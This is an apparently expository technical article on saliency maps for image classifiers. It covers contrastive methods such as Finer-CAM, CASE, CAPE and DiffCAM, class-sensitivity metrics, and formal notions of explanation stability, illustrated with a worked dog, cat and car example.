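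The reply is right about the map but doesn't justify the usual reading of it. A classifier picks the class with the highest logit, so the label depends only on differences between logits. A dog logit of 4.5 loses to a cat logit of 5. But the objection is too strong, because "dog" also had to beat "car", and the paws were the main reason it did. If step 3 is true for cats, the argument shows only that the map doesn't explain why the classifier chose "dog" rather than "cat".

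### Husky, dog or shih-tzu

*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) distinguished the question "Why P?" from "Why P, rather than Q?". In *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2026), Elisha, Cohen and colleagues add a second distinction, between explaining one class and explaining a group of related classes. Together, these give four basic types of question.

| | One class | Group of classes |
|---|---|---|
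| No rival | Why Husky? | Why Dog? |
| Named rival | Why Husky and not Shih-tzu? | Why Car and not Truck? |

Mixed questions are possible too, such as "Why sports car and not other cars?". Elisha and colleagues answer each question by changing the quantity that the saliency method explains. They use the class's score for a single class, the sum of the scores for a group, and a difference for a contrast. The same approach works for the dog, cat and car example, where dog and cat form a group of animals.

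| Question | Quantity explained | From paws | From ears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why dog? | Dog | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Why an animal? | Dog + cat | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| Why dog and not cat? | Dog − cat | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Why dog and not car? | Dog − car | 4.0 | 1.5 |

A saliency map that highlights the paws explains very well why the model recognized an animal. The brightest region moves to the ears only when the map contrasts the class with "cat".

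A question about one class is easy to confuse with a contrastive question, which asks why the model chose that class over others. Elisha and colleagues suggest that an answer to "Why Husky?" would highlight blue eyes or a distinctive fur pattern, because these separate huskies from other dogs. Those features answer the contrastive question, whereas a map for the husky logit alone may well be brightest on something that all dogs share.

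Their recipe for mixed questions also has a problem if the scores are logits. One of their groups contains ten kinds of car. If wheels add 3 to all ten logits, they don't distinguish a sports car from the others. But the recipe subtracts the sum of the other nine logits, so the wheels get 3 − 27 = −24 and look like strong evidence against "sports car". Subtracting their average instead would give 0.

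### Scoring answers to different questions

Elisha and colleagues argue that the usual tests of saliency maps suit only the question "Why Husky?". A deletion test, for instance, measures only one class's score, so it can't show whether the deleted pixels also supported a rival class.

They also criticize three existing contrastive metrics. CDS tracks only the target class after masking. CAUC compares two classes but multiplies their scores, which can make a useful map look bad. It also relies on a threshold that works poorly when a map has few zeros, as many transformer maps do. CDROP adjusts CAUC for how sparse the map is but has its other problems.

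The four replacement metrics black out the most salient pixels in steps, from 10% to 90% of the image, and track the probabilities of the relevant classes. For a contrast between A and B, CCS removes the pixels that favour B over A and measures how far A's probability then exceeds B's. CGC tests a class against the rest of its group, PGS tests a group by itself, and CGS tests one group against another.

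Elisha and colleagues applied these metrics to four networks and three image collections. The table shows some of the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. SHAP divides an output among the features using a rule from game theory, and IIA extends integrated gradients to several layers of the network. Higher is better for every metric except deletion.

| Method | Deletion | CDROP | CCS | CGC | PGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
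| IIA | 11.41 | 7.85 | 25.07 | 5.38 | 46.17 |
| Grad-CAM | 14.73 | 8.15 | 22.64 | 4.52 | 42.58 |
| ScoreCAM | 14.59 | 8.40 | 22.10 | 4.40 | 41.66 |
| Integrated gradients | 18.45 | 7.54 | 13.48 | 2.68 | 27.64 |
| SHAP | 20.29 | 5.63 | 15.91 | 3.32 | 33.16 |

The ranking of methods depends partly on the question. Integrated gradients scored better than SHAP on deletion but worse on all the new metrics. Elisha and colleagues adapted each method to the question before scoring it, so this reversal isn't purely an effect of the metrics. The scores also don't show how badly an ordinary, unadapted Grad-CAM map does when read as the answer to a contrastive question.

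IIA came first on every new metric but only third on CDROP. Elisha and colleagues take this as a sign that CDROP is flawed, since IIA's maps look focused and contrastive. That is weak evidence, because it relies on the assumption that IIA should rank first. Three of the four authors also helped devise IIA.

They also conclude that explaining groups is easier than explaining fine distinctions, because scores were much higher on PGS than on CCS or CGC. But these metrics have different formulas, so a 46 on one and a 5 on another aren't comparable. The published formula for PGS averages the fall in probability over a group of at least five classes. The classes' probabilities add up to at most 1, so the average fall can't exceed 0.2, or 20%. The reported values of around 46 must be on another scale or come from a different formula.

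### Comparing the maps for the top two classes

If the maps for "dog" and "cat" are bright in the same place, they don't help a reader understand why the classifier preferred one label. Williamson and colleagues tested how often this happens with common CAM methods. For each photograph, they computed a map for the classifier's first choice and another for its second. They then calculated what share of the brightest 5% of pixels the two maps had in common.

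Williamson and colleagues counted a method as class-sensitive if the median overlap was significantly below 50%. This is a lenient threshold, since two random sets of the same size would overlap by only about 5%. The test used four convolutional networks and two image collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-100. For each combination of network and collection, they sampled 1,000 images and kept those that the network had labelled correctly.

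The table gives the p-values for ImageNet. A value below 0.05 means the method passed. The test is one-sided, so a value near 1 means the overlap tended to be above 50%. CASE is the paper's own contrastive method.

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | ConvNeXt-Large | DenseNet-201 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | < 0.0001 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1 | < 0.0001 | 0.02 | < 0.0001 |
| ScoreCAM | < 0.0001 | 1 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
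| AblationCAM | 1 | 1 | 1 | < 0.0001 |
| LayerCAM | 1 | 1 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| CASE | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |

Grad-CAM passed only on DenseNet-201, where every other method also passed. Williamson and colleagues retrained the network on CIFAR-100 with five random seeds, and every method passed each time. They attribute this to the network's last convolution, in which fewer than 20 channels are active for a typical class, compared with several hundred in the other networks.

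A less favourable possible explanation is the choice of layer. In the standard DenseNet-201, the last convolution produces only 32 channels, and the network joins these to the output of earlier layers before classifying the image. The classifier therefore uses 1,920 channels, and a map from the last convolution leaves out nearly all of them. When Williamson and colleagues instead used the final normalisation layer, which has all 1,920, only ScoreCAM and CASE still passed. The other four methods had p-values of 1.

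Passing doesn't prove that a map is good, either. Random noise would pass easily. Williamson and colleagues note that ScoreCAM's maps were often identical or missing, even though it passed on three of the four networks.

### When the same bright region is correct for both classes

In the example with paws and ears, the maps for "dog" and "cat" are both brightest on the paws. Both maps are accurate, because the paws raise both logits by about 3. The CASE test would still count the complete overlap as a failure.

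Such overlap is likely in ImageNet photographs, where a classifier's top two classes for a lone dog may well be similar breeds. Eriksson and colleagues saw the same pattern in a classifier for bird species. They chose photographs for which the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. The ordinary maps for the top two species were very similar and differed mostly in intensity.

The coarse grid makes overlap even more likely. If the last feature map has 7 by 7 cells, 5% of the image is about two and a half cells. The test therefore mostly measures whether the two maps peak in the same place, and it ignores differences elsewhere.

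Williamson and colleagues' own results suggest that overlapping maps can highlight important pixels. They covered the brightest 5% and measured the fall in the classifier's confidence. On VGG-19, the average fall was 0.154 for LayerCAM, which failed the overlap test, and 0.102 for Grad-CAM++, the only older method that passed. They explain that covering a shared region can lower confidence more than covering a region that separates the classes.

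High overlap between the saliency maps for two classes is an error when the classifier uses different pixels to recognise each class. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) gives the example of a photograph of a zebra and an elephant. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a score back through the network layer by layer, highlighted both animals for either label. If the classifier recognises each animal from its own pixels, neither map should highlight the other animal.

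Sometimes the problem clearly lies in the saliency method. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, and several methods gave almost identical maps for both. The maps from these methods also changed little after the weights of convolutional layers were randomised. Shared paws can't explain this, because randomising those weights should have destroyed most of what the network had learned.

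For other methods, distinguishing a shared feature from an error requires a controlled test. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) generates an image feature that contributes to one output and has no effect on another. A map for the unaffected output shouldn't highlight that feature. More methods highlighted it anyway when it was the only feature in the image than when the image contained a separate feature for each output. So a method that correctly separates a dog from a cat beside it may still highlight the dog in its map for "cat" when the dog is alone in the image.

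*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses computer-generated birds with five removable parts: beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. Each of the 50 species has its own combination. The training images include birds with missing parts, so removing a part doesn't give the classifier an unfamiliar kind of picture.

To test class sensitivity, Hesse and colleagues choose two other species that each share a different pair of parts with the bird in the picture. One might have the same beak and feet, and the other the same wings and tail. The map for the first species should then give more importance to the beak and feet, and less to the wings and tail, than the map for the second. To ensure that the classifier depends on these parts, they count a picture only if removing the beak and feet lowers the classifier's output for the first species more than removing the wings and tail does, and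 the opposite holds for the second species.

This is a fairer test than measuring overlap alone, because the maps should differ only where the classifier's reliance differs. It doesn't cover paws, since the two species never share a part of the bird in the picture. The generated birds could cover that case if a tester chose two species with the same feet, removed the feet, and checked whether each map's score for the feet matched the fall in that species' logit.

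## Maps that explain one class against another

A contrastive map explains the difference between the logits of two classes instead of the logit of one, so contrasting "dog" with "cat" dims the paws, which both animals have. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* built such maps on Grad-CAM in 2020. Later methods differ mainly in what they compare the class with and how they remove what the two share.

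### Subtracting the rival's logit

Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the target class's logit $y^c$. *Finer-CAM* replaces that logit with

$$y^c-\gamma\,y^d,$$

where $d$ is a rival class and $\gamma$, the comparison strength, sets how much of the rival's logit to subtract. The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, so the channel weights subtract too:

$$\alpha_k^{c,d}=\alpha_k^c-\gamma\,\alpha_k^d.$$

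The remaining steps are the same as in Grad-CAM. The method doesn't need an image of the other class, because the classifier already contains the weights for that class.

An activation has the same value for every class, so contributions can be subtracted in the same way as weights. A feature's score is its contribution to the dog logit minus $\gamma$ times its contribution to the cat logit. Paws add 3.0 to the dog logit and 2.9 to the cat logit, so they score $3.0-2.9\gamma$. Ears add 1.5 to the dog logit and subtract 0.5 from the cat logit, so they score $1.5+0.5\gamma$.

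| γ | Paws | Ears |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary Grad-CAM) | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.44 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 0.6 (default) | 1.26 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.0 |

The brightest region moves from the paws to the ears once γ passes about 0.44. At the default setting, the ears win but the paws are still fairly bright. Rearranging the formula shows why:

$$y^c-\gamma y^d=(1-\gamma)\,y^c+\gamma\,(y^c-y^d).$$

At γ = 0.6, 40% of the map explains the dog logit and 60% explains the margin. The first part can therefore still change when every logit rises by the same amount, although the probabilities don't. Only γ = 1 cancels such an increase completely. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) describes a version in which the increase comes from a single channel. Suppose this channel adds 5 to the paws' contribution to each logit. At γ = 0.6, the paws then score 3.26, which is again higher than the ears' score.

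### Why subtracting two finished maps doesn't work

Subtracting the finished map for "cat" from the one for "dog" does not generally give the same answer as explaining "dog" against "cat" directly, because finished maps have lost their negative values and original scale. The two methods would agree if the maps kept both.

Suppose the dog also has a curled tail, which lowers the dog logit by 1 and the cat logit by 4. The tail is the best evidence for "dog" over "cat", because it adds 3 to the margin. The table uses γ = 1.

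| | Paws | Ears | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the margin | 0.1 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Dog map after ReLU | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Cat map after ReLU | 2.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference between these maps | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Difference after scaling each map from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The ReLU has erased the tail from both maps, so subtracting one from the other cannot recover it. *Finer-CAM* found that subtracting finished maps gave noisy results on real photographs. In *CAPE*, Chowdhury, Liao and colleagues had a similar problem with a photograph of a Siberian husky. The maps for "husky" and "malamute" had similar values, and their difference was hard to interpret because each map was scaled by its own maximum.

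### How much Finer-CAM improves the maps

The argument for Finer-CAM begins with the classifier's final weights. For two classes with weight lists $w^p$ and $w^q$, the cosine similarity is

$$S_{pq}=\frac{w^p\cdot w^q}{\lVert w^p\rVert_2\,\lVert w^q\rVert_2}.$$

The similarity between two classes' lists of weights is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. If the paw and ear activations are both 1 in the example, the similarity is 0.81 between "dog" and "cat" and −0.89 between "dog" and "car". *Finer-CAM* trained classifiers on three image collections and found that similarity was low on average, but each class had a few others with very similar weights. At the last layer, Grad-CAM uses these weights directly, so similar classes get similar maps. For a photograph of a blue grosbeak, the map was nearly identical to the one for the grandala, another blue bird.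 Contrasting the two classes moved the bright region to the wings, where the species differ in colour.

Because deletion tests track only the target's probability, *Finer-CAM* introduced the relative confidence drop. It covers the brightest pixels and computes

$$RD=(p^c-p^c_\star)-(p^d-p^d_\star),$$

where $p^c$ and $p^d$ are the probabilities of the target and the most similar class, and the star marks their values after covering. A high result means the target lost more probability than its rival did.

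In the three-class example with dog, cat and car, covering the ears gives a relative drop of 0.73 and covering the paws gives 0.14. The measure ranks the two regions correctly, but 0.14 is high for a feature that supplies only 0.1 of the margin between dog and cat. It is high because covering the paws moves probability from "dog" to "car", and the formula counts that as a loss relative to "cat".

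The main experiments explained a linear classifier on top of OpenCLIP, with γ at 0.6 and an average over the three most similar classes. These are the results for CUB, the collection of 200 bird species:

| | Grad-CAM | With Finer-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation (share of the map's total inside the bird's box) | 0.582 | 0.629 |
| Relative drop, top 5% of pixels covered | 0.101 | 0.112 |
| Relative drop, top 10% covered | 0.113 | 0.121 |
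| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.024 | 0.024 |

Localisation improves by 4.7 percentage points. Relative drop at 5% rises by about 11% of its original value, but that is only 1.1 points of probability. On photographs of cars, localisation rose only from 0.561 to 0.565. The improvements are small but very consistent. Across three CAM methods, five image collections and two image encoders, the relative drop at 5% rose in 29 of 30 combinations. The exception was Score-CAM with DINOv2 on a collection of 525 bird species, where it fell from 0.042 to 0.036.

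The localisation gain is weak evidence that the map found the right detail, because the box surrounds the whole bird and a map that highlights the wrong part still scores well. Li, Zhao and colleagues also object in *DiffCAM* that the localisation measure favours maps that concentrate their values on a few pixels, so sharpening a map can raise its score. The classifier identified only 58.4% of the CUB photographs correctly, so it is a questionable source of evidence about what distinguishes the species.

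### Removing a shared direction

CASE, the contrastive method that passed its own class-sensitivity test on every network, doesn't ask the user for a comparison strength. Williamson and colleagues first count which classes the classifier most often confuses with the target on held-out photographs. They take the top three and average the gradients of their logits. If $g$ is the target's gradient and $\bar g$ is this average, CASE keeps

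$$g^\perp=g-\frac{\langle g,\bar g\rangle}{\lVert\bar g\rVert^2}\,\bar g,$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. This operation, called projection, removes the part of $g$ that lies along the direction of $\bar g$. CASE then weights the feature maps with what is left.

Suppose the paw and ear activations are both 1 and "cat" is the only rival. The paw and ear gradients are (3.0, 1.5) for the target class and (2.9, −0.5) for "cat". CASE subtracts 7.95/8.66, or about 0.92, of the "cat" gradient from the target's, which leaves 0.34 for the paws and 1.96 for the ears. With one rival, CASE is therefore Finer-CAM with γ determined by the gradients.

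That value can be a poor choice, because projection removes everything along the rival's direction, including evidence against the rival. If the rival is "car", with gradient (−1, 0), the fraction is −3. The paws then score 3.0 − 3.0 = 0 and the ears 1.5. But the paws supply 4.0 of the 5.5 margin over "car", so CASE has removed the main evidence for "dog" over "car". This is probably rare, because CASE uses commonly confused classes as rivals, and their gradients tend to resemble the target's.

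A different failure occurs if the target's gradient is almost parallel to the average, because hardly any of it remains. Williamson and colleagues measured the length of $g^\perp$ as a fraction of the length of $g$ for 4,774 maps. None fell below one in 10,000, and their main threshold was one in a million. This rules out maps that are blank for this reason, but it is a weak check on whether a map means much. A map whose $g^\perp$ is only 1% as long as $g$ would pass, and the usual colour scale would still give it a deep red peak.

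Their test of covering the brightest 5% of pixels gave these average falls in the predicted class's probability:

| Method | ConvNeXt-Large | DenseNet-201 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASE | 0.205 | 0.116 | 0.141 | 0.132 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.192 | 0.113 | 0.136 | 0.133 |
| LayerCAM | 0.169 | 0.125 | 0.141 | 0.154 |
| ScoreCAM | 0.206 | 0.125 | 0.135 | 0.147 |

CASE did significantly better than LayerCAM on ConvNeXt-Large, but significantly worse than LayerCAM and ScoreCAM on VGG-19. Williamson and colleagues write that Grad-CAM++ also beat CASE on VGG-19, but in their own figures CASE did better than Grad-CAM++.

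The comparison with Grad-CAM showed no significant difference on any network. Real photographs may not separate shared and distinctive evidence as neatly as the paws and ears example, where a contrastive map would easily outperform Grad-CAM. One cell of a coarse grid can contain both a distinctive ear and the ordinary fur around it.

### Comparing with all classes or with other photographs

CAPE, by Chowdhury and colleagues, builds the contrast between classes into the classifier. An ordinary network pools its feature maps and then applies the softmax function once. CAPE applies it at every grid cell, which splits each cell into shares for the different classes. Scores of 3.0 for "dog" and 2.9 for "cat" give shares of 52% and 48%, while scores of 1.5 and −0.5 give 88% and 12%. A second softmax weights the cells by their average score over all classes, and each class's weighted shares add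 up to its probability.

CAPE compares each class with every other class at the same cell, and the maps for different classes are on the same scale. It gave the husky photograph a probability of 12.8% for "husky" and 10.9% for "malamute". Subtracting the "malamute" map from the "husky" map shows how much each cell contributes to the 1.9-point difference. One cell contributed 2.3 points towards "husky", and another contributed 1.9 points towards "malamute".

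In CAM's maps of ImageNet images, the bright areas for the top two classes overlapped by 84.4%, compared with 11.0% for a version of CAPE fitted to an already trained network. But CAPE replaces the classifier's final step, which lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 74.4%. The ordinary classifier had given the husky photograph 36.9% for "husky" and 14.7% for "malamute", a much clearer preference than CAPE's. Chowdhury and colleagues warn that CAPE's maps explain CAPE's own predictions and shouldn't be used to explain the original classifier.

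DiffCAM compares a photograph with a group of other photographs. Li and colleagues average each channel over the image to get a list of numbers $z$, and do the same for the reference photographs, whose mean is $\hat\mu$. The channel weights are

$$w=S_v^{-1}(z-\hat\mu),$$

where $S_v$ measures how the reference photographs vary among themselves. If the channels vary independently, each weight is the difference from the reference mean divided by the spread of that channel. A channel counts for a lot if its value would be unusual in the reference group.

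Li and colleagues illustrate the idea with a student who writes well but fails a language test because of poor reading. If the classifier is generally more sensitive to writing, its gradient points to writing as the reason for the failure. Comparing the student with those who passed points to reading instead.

The weights don't depend on the classifier's output, so DiffCAM also works on networks without class labels. It can compare an image with others of its own class. For handwritten zeros that a network had misread, mostly as sixes, it highlighted broken loops and stray marks that typical zeros lack.

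The same independence makes it risky to use DiffCAM to explain a decision. If all the reference cats are on grass, the pale floor may be the most unusual thing about the dog photograph. DiffCAM could then highlight the floor even if the classifier gives the floor's channel a weight of zero.

### The answer depends on the rival

*Finer-CAM* shows a bird for which the ordinary Grad-CAM map is bright on the yellow neck and chest. Comparing the bird with three similar species, one at a time, moved the bright region to the wing, the head and the back. All three maps can be correct, because different features may distinguish the bird from each species.

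*Finer-CAM* tested how much the choice of comparison class matters by comparing the target with the classifier's second, third and fourth predictions on the collection of 525 bird species. The relative drop at 5% was 0.198, 0.178 and 0.174 respectively. Ordinary Grad-CAM, which uses no comparison class, also scored 0.174, so using the fourth prediction gave no improvement. However, the test measures the loss relative to the most similar class, so explaining the margin over some other species adds little to a map's score. *Finer-CAM* acknowledges that comparing with the second prediction directly optimises the measure.

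Averaging over rivals doesn't remove the choice, because someone must still decide how to weight them. Eriksson and colleagues tested a method that weights each rival $s$ by its share of the probability that the target $t$ doesn't have:

$$\alpha_s=\frac{e^{y_s}}{\sum_{k\ne t}e^{y_k}}.$$

For gradient maps, subtracting the rival classes' maps with these weights gives the same map, up to scale, as explaining the target class's softmax probability. Stronger rivals count for more, and the user doesn't have to name one.

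| Reference | Paws | Ears |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Cat, γ = 0.6 | 1.26 | 1.8 |
| Car, γ = 0.6 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Plain average of cat and car, γ = 1 | 2.05 | 1.75 |
| Cat and car weighted by probability | 0.23 | 1.98 |

The plain average leaves the paws brightest because it gives "car" as much weight as "cat", although the classifier gave "car" a very low probability. Eriksson and colleagues found that the plain average made almost no difference to Grad-CAM maps of CUB birds, probably because equal weighting leaves each of the many rival classes with only a tiny weight.

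Probability weighting worked much better in an experiment on bird photographs where a second species was plausible. The test kept the areas with positive values for one species and blurred the rest. At first, the second species had an average of 28.8% of the probability shared by the top two. Keeping its ordinary Grad-CAM areas raised this to 46.1%, and keeping the areas from its probability-weighted contrastive map raised it to 75.9%. The test suits the contrastive method because the score is a probability, which is what the method explains. But an effect this large is still good evidence that the highlighted areas can determine which of two species the model favors.

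Contrasting two classes helps little when they don't look alike. Eshghi and colleagues consider the choice of reference class the main remaining problem for Finer-CAM, which works best when that class looks similar to the target. *Finer-CAM* reports that its maps can revert to ordinary ones if the target is very different from every other class.

### When the reader wants the shared evidence

A map that explains "dog" against "cat" leaves out the paws, even if the reader wants to know why the classifier recognised an animal. Chowdhury and colleagues found this problem in CAPE, whose maps omitted the parts of a dog that huskies and malamutes share. They added a second version, μ-CAPE, to restore those parts. On ImageNet, the overlap between the maps for the top two classes rose from 11.0% with CAPE to 70.3% with μ-CAPE. When they multiplied each photograph by its map, which dims everything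 outside the bright areas, the classifier's average loss of confidence was 12.7% with μ-CAPE and 17.5% with CAPE. The shared parts evidently add to the classifier's confidence.

Hiding shared evidence is a more serious problem when someone is checking whether a classifier relies on a shortcut. *Finer-CAM* gives the example of a bird on a beach and says the contrast has the advantage of suppressing the background when the rival species also tends to appear on beaches. This helps a reader compare the birds. But suppose the beach adds 4 to the logits of both species. At γ = 1 these contributions cancel and the beach disappears from the map, although it could make the classifier mislabel an inland bird photographed by the sea. An ordinary map for either species would show the beach.

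### Evidence in the wrong place

Changing the quantity a map explains doesn't correct errors in how the map distributes that quantity across the image. In the two-cell network from earlier, the activation was 1 on the dog and 3 on the floor, and the weights for "dog" were 2 and 0. If the weights for "cat" are 1 and 0, the dog cell supplies the whole margin of 1 between "dog" and "cat", and the floor cell still has no connection to either logit.

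Grad-CAM's average weight is 1 for "dog" and 0.5 for "cat". With γ = 1, the contrastive weight is 0.5, and the map is 0.5 on the dog and 1.5 on the floor, so the floor is still three times as bright. Applying HiResCAM to the margin correctly gives 1 on the dog and 0 on the floor.

In one of Eriksson and colleagues' maps, the weighted contrast for the top species was concentrated on a few spots of background, and they suggest that the model may have been using pixels outside the bird. But the model was a VGG-16, so Grad-CAM's averaging could also have produced those bright spots. Running HiResCAM on the same margin would help distinguish these explanations.

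*Finer-CAM* also shows photographs where Grad-CAM highlighted large areas away from the object and contrasting the classes did not help, often when the classifier had chosen the wrong label. The paper's main experiments used the base-size OpenCLIP transformer, in which Baxevanakis and colleagues found background tokens that store information about the whole image. If a token located in the sky stores the colour of a bird's wing, a contrast between two species could correctly pick out that colour but highlight the sky.

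## What it means for an explanation to be stable

Re-saving the dog photograph as a compressed file changes most of its pixels by an amount nobody can see. If the brightest region of the saliency map then moves from the floor to the dog's head, the map is unstable in one sense but may still be stable in another. The table lists four senses of "stable" that researchers have expressed as formulas.

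| What changes | What should stay the same |
|---|---|
| The pixels, slightly | The saliency map |
| How much of the image the classifier sees | The predicted label |
| The random choices in training | The saliency map |
| The pixels, slightly | The body part that a prototype matches |

### Small changes to the image

*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) measures how much a map changes relative to the change in the image. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, write the measure as

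$$S(x)=\max_{x'}\frac{\lVert e_x-e_{x'}\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}.$$

Here $x$ is the image, $e_x$ is its map, and $x'$ ranges over slightly altered versions of the image that keep the same label. A low $S$ means the map is stable. People call $S$ a local Lipschitz ratio because a function is Lipschitz if a ratio like this never exceeds some fixed number.

There is no standard threshold for a low enough ratio. The 2018 paper leaves this to the application and only compares methods with one another. That comparison needs care, because multiplying every value in a map by ten also multiplies the ratio by ten, although the map would look the same on the usual colour scale. A method that gives every image the same map also gets a ratio of zero, the best possible score.

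The ratio also doesn't show whether the brightest region will move. Suppose the map has a value of 0.50 on the floor and 0.49 on the dog's head, and a change to the photograph with a norm of 0.1 raises the head's value by 0.02.

| | Floor | Head |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Altered photograph | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The ratio for this alteration is 0.02/0.1 = 0.2. The map has hardly changed, but its brightest region has moved across the image because the two regions were nearly tied. Anyone who looks only at the brightest region will think the map has changed a lot.

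The gap between the two regions determines how easily this can happen. If the image changes by $d$, the map changes by at most $S\cdot d$, so the difference between two of its values changes by at most $\sqrt2\,S\,d$. The floor therefore stays ahead of the head as long as

$$\sqrt2\,S\,d<\text{gap}.$$

With $S=0.2$ and a gap of 0.01, this guarantees the order only for changes smaller than 0.035. If the head's value were 0.20 instead of 0.49, the order would be guaranteed for changes up to about 1.06.

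Paws and ears can also be tied for brightest, as they were in the contrastive map with a comparison strength of about 0.44. Near that setting, tiny changes determine which is brightest.

### When a map should change

A high ratio may come from an erratic model rather than from the explanation method. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) show in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* that models whose outputs vary smoothly near an input tend to have more robust explanations there.

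*ExSum* (2022) argues that robustness generally conflicts with correctness. Its example is a decision tree that first checks whether one feature is above a threshold. Two inputs with values of 2.99 and 3.01 for that feature go down different branches, and the tree probably uses different features for each. A correct explanation should then change abruptly, even though the inputs are nearly identical. *ExSum* accepts that such behaviour is harder for people to understand.

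It's also possible to make maps more stable by averaging away detail. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their gradient maps. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that its Lipschitz ratio is at most

$$\frac{G}{2\sigma},$$

where $G$ is the largest size of the model's gradient and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. Doubling the noise halves this limit. With enough noise, the limit approaches zero and any two photographs get almost the same map. The average describes how the classifier behaves on noisy versions of the dog photograph, which may differ from how it behaves on the photograph itself.

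Agarwal and colleagues try to separate justified changes in an explanation from unjustified ones. They point out that the Lipschitz ratio ignores what happens inside the model. In a small network they trained on a two-class problem, some altered inputs kept their label but had internal representations closer to those of the other class. The explanation ought to change if the network reaches the same label through different internal representations.

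Their Relative Stability measures therefore divide the percentage change in the map by one of three quantities:

$$\max_{x'}\frac{\left\lVert (e_x-e_{x'})/e_x\right\rVert}{\max\big(D(x,x'),\epsilon\big)}.$$

| Measure | $D(x,x')$ |
|---|---|
| Relative Input Stability | Percentage change in the input |
| Relative Representation Stability | Percentage change in a hidden layer's output |
| Relative Output Stability | Change in the logits |

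The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by a number close to zero. Despite the names, higher values mean less stable explanations.

In the tied map, the head's value rises by 0.02/0.49, or 4.1%. If the photograph changed by 1% and the last feature maps by 8%, the map changed about four times as much as the photograph (an input measure of 4.1) but about half as much as the feature maps (a representation measure of 0.51). The jump from the floor to the head may therefore reflect a real change in the classifier's computation.

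These measures work poorly on maps with dark areas because the formula divides by each cell's original value. Grad-CAM sets many cells to exactly zero, and $\epsilon$ doesn't prevent the resulting division by zero. Very faint cells can also distort the result, since a change from 0.001 to 0.003 is a 200% increase and would far outweigh the 4.1% change on the dog's head.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the measures on tabular data about credit, bail and income, not on images, and they didn't test Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad was the most stable method when they accounted for changes inside the model or in its output, beating the others by an average of 12.7%.

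### Showing the classifier more of the image

People often assume that a bright region is enough for the classifier to recognise the object. One way to test this is to black out everything else, check the label, and then uncover more of the photograph. If the region is enough, the label shouldn't change.

The label a model gives when shown only the highlighted parts of an image sometimes changes very easily. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) gives the example of a goldfish photograph. A vision transformer still labelled it "goldfish" when it was given only the top quarter of the patches, as ranked by SHAP, but uncovering one more patch changed the label to "axolotl".

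Xue and colleagues call an explanation incrementally stable with radius $r$ if adding any $r$ or fewer patches leaves the label unchanged. Checking every possible addition of any size is infeasible because, with 16 of 64 patches visible, there are $2^{48}$ (about 280 trillion) ways to uncover some of the rest.

Their solution is to change the classifier. The new version covers patches at random, keeping each with probability $\lambda$, and averages the original classifier's predictions over many such images. An extra patch can matter only when the random covering spares it, so it changes each class probability by at most $\lambda$. In the worst case, the leading class loses $\lambda$ and its rival gains $\lambda$, which narrows the gap by $2\lambda$. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two highest probabilities for the masked image, the guaranteed radius is

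$$r=\frac{p_A-p_B}{2\lambda}.$$

With probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 and $\lambda=1/4$, the radius is 1.6, so adding any one patch does not change the label. A mask that shows only the paws gives a margin of 0.1 between "dog" and "cat", which corresponds to probabilities of about 0.525 and 0.475. If the averaged classifier gave these probabilities, the radius would be only 0.1, so the label would not be guaranteed to stay the same after adding even one patch.

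The gap can't exceed 1, so guaranteeing even one patch requires $\lambda$ to be at most 1/2. The averaged classifier must then classify images with at least half their visible patches covered, on average. Xue and colleagues found that accuracy fell as $\lambda$ got smaller, especially for ResNet-50. The guarantee is also conservative. When they searched for harmful additions in 250 photographs, the label often stayed the same with additions covering up to half the image. The guarantee applies only to the averaged classifier, not to the original one.

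Incremental stability compares the label after adding patches with the label of the masked image, not with the label of the whole photograph. Suppose the classifier chooses "cat" when it sees only the bright, bare floor, and still chooses "cat" after someone uncovers a few more patches. The explanation is incrementally stable even if the classifier labels the whole photograph "dog". Xue and colleagues separately require consistency, meaning that the masked image must get the same label as the original, so the floor needs to pass both tests.

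### How often the label survives

A guarantee about every possible addition fails if just one addition changes the label, however many others are harmless. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, instead measure how often the label survives. If $\alpha$ is the original mask and $\Delta_r$ is the set of masks that add at most $r$ patches, the stability rate is

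$$\tau_r=\Pr_{\alpha'\sim\Delta_r}\big[f(x\odot\alpha')\cong f(x\odot\alpha)\big],$$

where $\cong$ means that the classifier chooses the same label and every mask in $\Delta_r$ is equally likely.

Suppose the dog photograph has five patches: paws, ears, a striped blanket, wall and floor. The mask shows only the paws, which gives "dog" a margin of 0.1 over "cat". The ears would add 2.0 to the margin, the blanket would lower it by 0.3, and the wall and floor have no effect. Uncovering just the blanket in addition to the paws gives a margin of −0.2, so the label changes to "cat". If the ears are also uncovered, the label stays "dog".

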